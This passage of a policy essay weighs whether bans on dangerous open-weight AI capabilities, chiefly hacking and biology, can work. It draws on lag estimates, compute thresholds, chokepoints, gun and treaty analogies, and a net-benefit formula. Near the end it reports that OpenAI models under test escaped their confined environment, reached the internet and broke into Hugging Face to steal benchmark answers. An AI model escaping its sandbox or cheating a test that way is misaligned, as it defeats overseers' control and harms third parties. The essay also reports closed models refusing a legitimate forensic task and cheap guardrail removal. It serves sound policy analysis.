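A company that trails the frontier can catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Anthropic, which wants the government to crack down on large-scale distillation, argues that the practice lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chip supply would normally permit. It thinks distillation can bring them to within a few months of American developers, though not level with them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributes Moonshot's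 Kimi K3 to scaling up familiar ingredients such as data, algorithms and tools, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic have.

Distillation weakens a ban on publishing weights, because a rival can train a model on a closed model's outputs without obtaining its weights. A ban on distillation would still leave rivals the ordinary methods that Lambert describes.

Attackers benefit once a company that has caught up publishes its model's weights. Researchers usually measure this delay by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates. AISI has also estimated the delay for hacking, and Sebastian Raschka has estimated it for general ability.

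| Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| General, on an index that combines many benchmarks | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| General, on a different index | About 3 months | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Hacking, in short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
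| Hacking, on an index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The lag is short, but it does not seem to be shrinking steadily. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its July results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested both models on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On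 this one test, an open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview after about four months.

Other tests of GLM-5.3 were less dramatic. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular, in which the model completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, code memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Scores on public code may therefore exaggerate how well a model finds flaws in software it has never seen. But memorisation cannot fully explain the model's success, because Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in device software.

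A developer cannot recall published weights or easily repair them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for Z.ai, points out that later fixes reach only the users who choose to install them, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

Removing a model's guardrails is quick and cheap compared with training it, and only one person has to do it, since that person can share the altered copy. Kumari reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and that the model still performed most of its normal tasks. Sometimes there is little to remove, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. A law that allowed publication only if the model had guardrails would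 do little to stop a determined attacker.

### Why the capability is hard to define in law

A ban also has to specify which models it covers. Regulators have often based this on the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can calculate it in advance, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's general index and the original GPT-4 scores 126, a difference almost three times as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. xAI's Grok 4 scores 147 and took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, according to an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. If that is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered Grok 4 but not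 the equally capable Kimi K2.5, which took less than an eightieth of the computation.

Better training methods keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires. Distillation lowers it further, because the weaker model's total excludes the computation used to train the stronger one. Regulators can also easily miss modified models, since a developer can specialise an existing model for hacking with far less computation than it took to train. The Diffusion Rule had a provision for retrained open-weight models, but it started at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole training of Kimi K2.5.

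Regulators could lower the threshold, but then it would cover many harmless models. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticises rigid thresholds for both missing dangerous models and catching harmless ones. He would rather control specific abilities that a model has shown in rigorous tests, such as consistently writing attacks on critical software flaws. This is closer to what regulators care about, but it requires tests that they and developers can trust, and Irregular's experience with memorised code suggests that scores can easily mislead.

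A ban also requires a legal definition of the ability, which is difficult in hacking because attackers and defenders need such similar skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The browser's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. To do this, a model has to read a change in the code and understand which flaw it repairs, and the people who maintain the browser need the same skill.

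If a legislature banned only the last step, writing a working attack, the ban would also cover security teams, who do this to find out whether a flaw is serious. They differ from criminals in permission and purpose, which no test of the weights can detect. A company that runs a closed model can at least ask its customers who they are and what they are working on, but nobody can ask this of a person who has downloaded the weights.

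### What still slows the spread

Anyone can download the best open-weight models, but few people have a machine that can run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and a recommended set-up has 64 or more specialised chips, according to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the report's index, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

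But attackers do not have to own the hardware. They can rent it or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its 32-step simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Regulators might be able to stop some attackers through the companies that rent out computers, but hardware is still a weaker obstacle than the price of 64 chips would suggest. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics processor matched frontier models within a year or less, but the wide gaps in Mozilla's figures suggest this may no longer be true.

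How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the task. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that open models have nearly caught up in coding and general knowledge but do worse in reasoning and in complex tasks that they carry out on their own. Breaking into a defended network is one such task. AISI found a lag of four to five months on short hacking exercises and almost seven on long simulated attacks, though it considers the second figure weaker evidence. It also warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other capabilities, so they don't show how long a ban on help with biological weapons would remain effective.

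The short lag also depends on a handful of companies that train near the frontier and choose to publish their weights. Eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, had open weights in August 2026, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. If Beijing restricted the export of weights, attackers elsewhere would have to wait for other publishers. In December, Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the closed frontier, compared with about three months for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. By that estimate, losing access to new Chinese models would add only about three months to the lag.

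Developers may also learn to publish models that lack the dangerous knowledge. A model acquires most of its core knowledge in its initial training, and Casper and colleagues explain that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data therefore gives more durable protection than teaching the model to refuse. One team built a filter that used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. Researchers do not yet know whether a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from harmless text. Anthropic also mentions modular training, in which developers build a model in separable parts, as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

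Such methods would help more against biological weapons than against hacking, because a developer can leave most virology out of the training data and still sell a useful model, whereas customers want models that understand software. The methods also do nothing about models already in circulation, and they depend on developers being willing to use them. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this burdensome. That might be enough to stop a novice, who would need both the missing data and the skill to use it.

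A ban on a hacking capability, then, cannot stay effective for years. If it binds only American developers, attackers with money and some skill can expect an open-weight equivalent about four to seven months after the capability is first released. People with only a home computer may have to wait a year or longer. A ban that also bound the Chinese publishers would last longer, but it would have to cover more potential developers each year as training became cheaper. It is less certain that a ban on biological capabilities would fail, because researchers have measured the lag less thoroughly and filtering training data might keep the knowledge out of future models. A rule aimed at the frontier itself can still be effective, because regulators have only a small number of companies to watch.

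## What an imperfectly enforced ban can still achieve

Even if some attackers can obtain a banned capability within months, the ban can still stop others and delay those who evade it. Evasion therefore does not prove that a ban is useless, although opponents often claim it does. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on which attackers it stops and how many lawful users lose the capability.

### "Only outlaws will have guns"

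MacCarthy compares the claim that nobody could enforce a ban on dangerous open-weight models to a slogan of American gun control opponents: "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." MacCarthy replies that many countries have banned guns anyway, and that the public is much safer as a result. Governments also outlaw child pornography and pirated copies of copyrighted works, although people willing to break the law can still find both.

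MacCarthy opposes banning open-weight models in general but would make an exception for those that fail a safety review, because a review has little force if a developer can publish a failed model anyway.

The slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns" is literally true of any gun ban, since anyone who keeps a banned gun is an outlaw. But the harm a ban prevents depends on how many outlaws will have guns, which the slogan leaves open.

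Guns are also a doubtful comparison. Somebody has to make and transport each gun, and when the police seize one, there is one fewer in circulation. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and seizing one copy leaves all the others. Child abuse images and pirated films are closer to AI models. Large commercial sites remove them, but determined people find them elsewhere. MacCarthy expects outlawed models to go underground in the same way and become as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as anything else on the dark web. This would keep businesses from building on unsafe models. It would reduce deliberate attacks only if some would-be attackers were as easily put off as those businesses.

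### Which companies a ban can reach

MacCarthy argues that attackers could not easily obtain an outlawed model, because they would have to go through a download site or a cloud company, and American law can reach both. Khawam (2026) likewise writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues for abandoning export controls, directs policymakers to the firms that provide access to models.

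A download site can delete a forbidden model within hours, but altered versions are harder to find, and there can be many of them. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on one family, Alibaba's Qwen. People who already have the weights can also share them through file-sharing networks or sites abroad. Deletion therefore does little to stop an attacker who was waiting for the release, but it does more to hinder someone who starts looking a year later and doesn't know where else to find the model.

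Some cloud companies sell access to a particular model, and since they have to tell customers which model it is, regulators can check. Others rent out computers on which customers install whatever they like. To find a forbidden model there, a company would have to inspect the machines its customers rent, and many lawful customers would object. A ban on hosting would therefore quickly end the open sale of access to a model, but it would do much less to stop private use on rented computers, and nothing to stop people running small models at home. The largest models need dozens of specialised chips, so attackers who want to use them and cannot buy the hardware have to get access through someone else.

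The US government has considered several rules of this kind. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence. In 2026 Lawfare described a reported plan to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, has discussed barring companies from hosting unapproved models. A cloud company could comply with such a rule by checking a list instead of judging whether each model is dangerous. But the rule would also keep harmless models off the market until someone reviewed them.

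Any of these rules would need clear boundaries. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, to a version that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative on a European host. Covering more of these cases would affect more lawful users, but if a rule covers none of them, an attacker can use a derivative.

MacCarthy sees the main difficulty as the number of facilities, developers and customers outside the United States, and proposes cooperating with China, which already works with American police against child pornography networks and online scam centres. To gain leverage, the United States would allow only models that had passed its safety reviews into its market. The August exemption for open-weight models removes that leverage.

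Beijing has since acted on its own, and the discussions that Uren mentioned in July led to a draft rule on 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft adds 40 technologies to China's export control list. Companies could not export 14 of them at all and would need a licence for the other 26. Exporters had to start registering immediately, before the rule was final. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the criteria for AI models include training with 10²⁶ operations, a size of two trillion parameters (weights) or more, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The leaderboard criterion targets frontier models, because it applies to whichever models are best at the time.

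If China's final rule treats publishing weights as an export, the main suppliers of strong open-weight models will need permission from a government that can easily enforce the rule against them. ChinaTalk finds it unclear whether publishing weights would count, because a model is not a physical item that crosses a border. The draft is also not mainly a safety measure. In recent years the export list has covered technologies that give China leverage over other countries, so officials might well license a dangerous model if exporting it served China's interests.

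### A plan to keep AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper Toner was answering, contains the most detailed plan for using chokepoints. In it, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that governments deny terrorists dangerous AI much as they deny them uranium and nerve agents. The plan has three parts, covering chips, secrets and the models themselves.

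The part on chips, "compute security", is meant to establish where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and even buyers with a good record would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check their chips against the records. The chips could also help to enforce the rules. A chip can estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from how long signals take to arrive from known points, and could switch itself off in the wrong country. It could also require regular authorisation to keep working, or connect only to chips on an approved list.

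Hendrycks and colleagues think information security can keep a company's model weights and research ideas from terrorists and disloyal employees, but probably not from a superpower. Trying to keep them from a superpower could take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals at American companies. They worry more about developers publishing dangerous weights than about a rival state stealing them, so they propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist.

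The third part, "AI security", covers guardrails, government tests of those guardrails, and checks on customers. A virologist could get access to dangerous knowledge after proving a legitimate need, and the company could withdraw that access from anyone who misused it.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect any of these measures to work perfectly. They write that the chip features are meant to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to achieve perfect security, and they present the guardrails as layers that make up for each other's weaknesses. The objection that the measures will sometimes fail is therefore weak. Toner's stronger objection is that attackers need fewer chips every year, so inspectors would have to track ever smaller quantities.

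The plan also depends heavily on the agreement about virology models. Customer checks do not apply to a model that anyone can download, and users can remove its guardrails. If China or another country with capable developers stayed outside the agreement, chip controls would be the main remaining obstacle, and they are better suited to preventing the training of new models than the use of a published one.

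### Whether a ban misses the attackers

The usual objection to these proposals is that criminals will ignore them. Dario Amodei made a version of this objection in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, after reports that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He agreed that open weights may make misuse more likely, but argued that the ban would not reduce that risk because people who carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been the goal.

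This argument is convincing against a ban on use by businesses, which applies to people who were not going to attack anyone. It is weaker against a ban on releasing or hosting a dangerous model, because attackers who ignore the law may still depend on companies that obey it for access to the model.

Amodei prefers to act earlier, by withholding chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei says the tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Amodei and MacCarthy largely agree on testing. MacCarthy wants to ban open-weight models that fail, while the July statement does not settle what should happen to them.

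### How much risk a leaky ban removes

A ban can remove most of the risk of an attack even if some attackers evade it. Suppose that 20 people would attempt an attack if they had some capability, and that each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a ban stops 16 of them, the chance falls by almost four-fifths, to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%.

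But people who can evade a ban are probably also better at carrying out attacks. Suppose that the four who evade it each have a 4% chance of success and the other 16 each have only a 0.25% chance. The average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one success without a ban is still about 18%. With the ban, that chance is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. The ban stops the same 16 people as before but lowers the risk by only about three percentage points.

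These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person tries once, that the attempts are independent and that all successful attacks do the same damage. It also assumes that a ban has no effect on those who evade it, which is unlikely. An attacker who has to use an older model, or fewer chips, will often do worse. If that reduced each of the four skilled attackers' chance of success from 4% to 3%, the overall risk would fall from 15% to about 11%, which is about as much as it would fall if the ban stopped all the unskilled attackers.

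How much risk an imperfectly enforced ban removes depends partly on how much of an attack the model can carry out itself. If it can do almost all of it, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's simulated network with its guardrails off, the user's skill matters less and attackers' chances of success become more equal. A ban that stops most attackers then removes most of the risk. A biological attack still takes laboratory skill, so attackers' chances probably vary more.

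A second calculation brings in the defenders. Let H be the harm that attackers would do with the capability, over and above what they could do without it, and let P be the harm that defenders would prevent with it. A ban removes a share *a* of attackers' use and a share *d* of defenders' use, and has other costs C, such as enforcement. Then:

net benefit = *a*H − *d*P − C

The table shows the result for three bans when H is 100, P is 60 and C is 10.

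| Ban | *a* | *d* | Harm prevented (*a*H) | Protection lost (*d*P) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most attackers evade it and most defenders obey it | 0.3 | 0.8 | 30 | 48 | −28 |
| It stops more attackers and exempts many defenders | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | +32 |
| Most attackers evade it, but it exempts nearly all defenders | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 | 6 | +14 |

The gun slogan describes the top row, where the ban takes the capability away from people who obey the law. The same share of attackers evade the ban in the bottom row, but it still does more good than harm because few defenders lose the capability. A ban that removes 80% of defensive use has to remove 58% of attackers' use to break even. If it removes no defensive use, removing 10% of attackers' use is enough.

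The formula treats harm as proportional to use, although one skilled group might do more damage than a thousand amateurs. It treats H and P as separate, although a working ban would leave defenders fewer attacks to prevent. It covers a single period, but *a* shrinks as the capability spreads. Nobody has measured *a* or *d* for an AI model. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that evidence of a leak concerns only one of its five quantities.

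### What a delay is worth

A ban that attackers eventually evade may still delay them. The best evidence on this in AI comes from American export controls on chips, which restrict the hardware used to build models rather than the models themselves. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours such controls, argues that they delay and degrade China's ability to train advanced AI and give the United States more time.

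The controls have often failed to keep restricted chips from Chinese companies, partly because those companies rented them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of top importers of these chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. An October 2023 rule forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not state whether this covered rentals. BIS now maintains that the rule always covered them.

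The rule against such rentals came out in November 2026, about three years later. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips among several buildings. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

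The export controls have still raised China's costs. China's leading chip maker, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it has to use an older method with many more steps. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), SMIC's chips cost an estimated 40 to 50% more to make than comparable chips from the Taiwanese company TSMC, and as few as 20% of SMIC's work. SMIC can produce near-frontier chips, but only in small quantities.

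It is harder to tell how much this has delayed Chinese AI models. Chinese open-weight models now trail the closed frontier by only a few months, but nobody knows how small the gap would be without the export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but points out that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models, partly because more efficient methods can make up for scarce chips. Just Security concludes that such controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

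The value of a delay also depends on whether it happens once or repeatedly. Suppose attackers with a certain capability would do $100 million of damage a year, and a ban keeps them from getting it for six months. The ban prevents $50 million of damage and then stops working. A rule that applies to each new generation of frontier models could delay every new capability by six months, so the benefit would recur. Defenders could increase the benefit by using each delay to repair the flaws that the new models can find.

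### Punishment and liability

A ban that fails to stop people still gives the state grounds to punish them. Existing law already allows much of this punishment without a ban on an AI capability. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years each for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024. Uren reports that the US Justice Department links the group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments, and hopes the recent arrests will quiet the group for a while.

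A ban on possessing or supplying something lets the authorities act before anyone is hurt. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors relied on false statements in the order, and Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress tightened the rules on transferring dangerous pathogens the following year. Similarly, a ban on hosting would let a regulator fine a company for offering a model that had failed its safety review, without waiting for an attack.

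The threat of punishment works poorly on some attackers. Many members of Scattered Spider were teenagers. According to the cybercrime expert Allison Nixon, whom Uren cites, the FBI does not arrest juveniles, and young people with no concept of the future are hard to deter. Prison is also unlikely to deter someone who wants to start a pandemic, or a hacker in a country that will not extradite.

A ban would make it easier for victims to sue companies that ignored it, even if regulators could not fully enforce it. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if it injures someone the law was meant to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues would go further and presume that developers are partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause significant harm. They prefer this to licensing because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep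 up. Because developers of open-weight models cannot monitor users, this presumption might have almost the same effect on them as a ban on publishing the most capable models.

### What a law expresses

Laws can also change behaviour by declaring what a society considers acceptable. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the expressive function of law (*On the Expressive Function of Law*, 1996). One of his examples is the rule that people must clean up after their dogs. The police rarely enforce it, but dog owners learn from it what others expect and risk disapproval if they break it.

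In *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007), Patricia Funk tested whether a law can change behavior without a meaningful penalty, using Swiss cantons that had made voting compulsory but imposed only a token fine. Turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished the duty to vote, so the law seems to have worked mostly by signalling that citizens ought to vote.

A norm could influence AI developers deciding whether to publish a model, the staff of download sites, and hobbyists who remove guardrails for fun or on principle. Many of them care about their reputation and do not want to help a terrorist. But a norm against removing guardrails would have to persuade nearly everyone with the skill to do it, because a single person can share an altered copy with the whole world. Partial compliance is more useful when the norm is to clean up after a dog, since each owner who obeys makes the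 street a little cleaner. A norm is therefore more likely to work on the few companies that can train a frontier model than on the many people who can modify one.

Sunstein also warns against supporting a law only for the statement it makes. Its supporters should have good reason to think it will improve norms, and should consider its other effects. Millions of people openly ignored American alcohol prohibition, which shows that a law can fail to create the norm it expresses. Someone who defends an unenforceable AI ban as a signal still has to show that the relevant people would respond to it.

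### Evidence from gun restrictions

MacCarthy cites no study for the claim that gun bans have greatly improved public safety. The best-known case is Australia, which banned semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. The government bought back about 650,000 guns, roughly a fifth of the country's stock.

*Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010) compared Australian states where the government had bought more guns per person with states where it had bought fewer. It estimated that the buyback reduced firearm suicides by almost 80%, and found no significant change in deaths by other means. Its estimate for firearm homicides was similar in size but much less precise. *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths* (Lee and Suardi, 2010) instead looked for sudden breaks in the national figures over time, and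 found little evidence that the buyback affected firearm suicides or homicides.

*Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia* (Chapman et al., 2016) counted 13 shootings that killed at least five victims in the 18 years up to the reform and none in the following two decades. Gun deaths also fell faster after the reform than before. But suicides and homicides by other means fell even more, so the study could not attribute the decline in gun deaths to the law. Mass shootings have occurred since, including one at Bondi Beach in December 2025 that killed 15 people.

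The evidence for an effect is strongest for suicide, which is often impulsive. A person in a crisis without a gun at hand may not go looking for one, so even a small obstacle can save a life. Some would-be hackers may be equally impulsive, but a group that spends months planning an attack is not. The Australian result therefore supports the idea that an imperfectly enforced ban stops casual misuse better than determined misuse.

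The American ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, resembles a ban on open-weight models more closely, because people could keep and resell guns and magazines made before it took effect. It prohibited the manufacture and sale of certain new semi-automatic guns and of new magazines that hold more than ten rounds. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper et al., 2004) examined police data from several cities and found that the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72%. However, criminals' use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s, which the researchers attributed to the huge stock of exempt magazines. They could not clearly credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence.

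Weights that are already public are like those magazines, except that they never wear out and anyone can copy them. A ban on future releases would leave those weights available, so it could reduce the risk only from abilities that no published model has yet.

### Evidence from the Biological Weapons Convention

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a model for their agreement on virology models. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspection system. Negotiators spent years drafting one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

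The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and concluded that the anthrax had escaped from it. President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the illegal programme in 1992, some 17 years after the treaty took effect.

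The Soviet case is a very clear failure of enforcement, and it fits the slogan about outlaws, since the United States had destroyed its own biological weapons. But President Richard Nixon had renounced them in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because American officials doubted their military value. The United States therefore gave up little by joining the treaty, and the treaty did not cause the American decision.

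No study can show how many countries would have built biological weapons without the Biological Weapons Convention, because governments hide such programmes and there is no world without the treaty to compare with ours. Its visible effects are modest. No government today openly claims to have biological weapons, and those that want them have to work in secret, which makes it harder to recruit scientists and test weapons. The treaty also requires members to ban the weapons in their own countries. The United States did so in 1990 with a law that prosecutors can use against individuals.

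The treaty can be worth having despite the Soviet violations because it prohibits so little that anyone legitimately needs. It allows work with dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, so laboratories can continue to develop vaccines. In the formula, *d* is close to zero, so the treaty is worthwhile even if it prevents only a little harm. An agreement not to publish the weights of expert virology models would affect more lawful users, but Hendrycks and colleagues would let virologists use such models through a company that checks who they are. A similar exemption for hacking is harder to write because far more people legitimately need the capability, and many of them want to run the model on their own machines.

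## The harm that a ban can do

The argument for tolerance rests partly on the premise that a ban which fails to stop attackers does more harm than it prevents. In the net-benefit formula, C stands for all of this harm except lost protection. Critics of bans think C is much larger than the cost of enforcement, because it also includes the harm that results from how frustrated users, officials and courts react to a ban.

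### Where the users go

A ban can push people to continue the banned activity where it is harder to monitor. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions on open-weight models will do this unless users have a supervised alternative. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation.

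Most of Gomes's evidence concerns something else. The firmest item is a case about chips, in which American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Another is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisation prohibited. But breaking an employer's rule is rarely a crime, and many public tools are commercial services whose operators can watch for misuse. Gomes also cites the two million models on Hugging Face and the popularity of programs for running them at home, but no ban drove people to those.

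Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and lifted the block late that month after OpenAI had responded to them. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the activity of software developers in Italy with that of developers in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all. On the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a new version of their software, but their release rate then recovered. Within a week, Italians were searching significantly more often for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and making more use of the anonymity network Tor.

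The disruption was probably smaller than the drop in releases suggests. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in other measures of the developers' work, or in any measure for developers without an affiliation. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated the immediate loss of productivity at 8.7%. Some developers may also have switched tools instead of evading the ban, since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout (*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, 2024). The Italian case is still the best evidence that people look for ways around a ban on an AI model within days, even when legal substitutes exist.

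Where users go after a ban depends on what it takes away from them. If a government shuts down a closed model, some customers will turn to open-weight models, which Casper and colleagues say nobody can generally monitor centrally. A ban on open-weight models would split their users. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) found that many members of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines wanted privacy or an escape from the filters on commercial services. They would probably keep their copies. Businesses might well move to closed services, where developers can watch for misuse. Many customers already pay several times the price of an open model for a closed one, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that some need a supplier they can hold to account, which a downloaded file does not provide. A ban on open weights could therefore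 make more of the lawful use possible to monitor, but the rest harder to detect. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more people where their use can be monitored.

Governments look for alternatives too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the June directive with American control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to switch it off in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although many of the European countries were American allies. After the directive, the French president warned that Europe could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. A commentary published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers are now looking elsewhere, but this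 is the commentator's impression, and a few months is too short to test it.

### When defenders lose a tool

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and had confined them to a closed environment, where they could install software packages only through an internal server. The models found an unknown flaw in that server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model download site, to steal the answers to the test.

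Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an unknown attacker had broken into the company's systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source of the attack. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with AI tools and wanted to use AI again to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, staff first sent this material to leading closed models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then did the analysis with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which took hours instead of the usual days. Because the team ran this model on its own machines, none of the credentials in the log had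 to leave the company.

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) observes that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had failed it. Sherman grants that Chinese models carry risks, such as hidden flaws that someone could exploit later, but thinks policymakers should find out which models help defenders before restricting any.

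Supporters of a ban can reply that developers' guardrails, not a law, prevented the American models from helping, and that developers can adjust those guardrails. Hugging Face itself writes that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*), though his business is built on such models.

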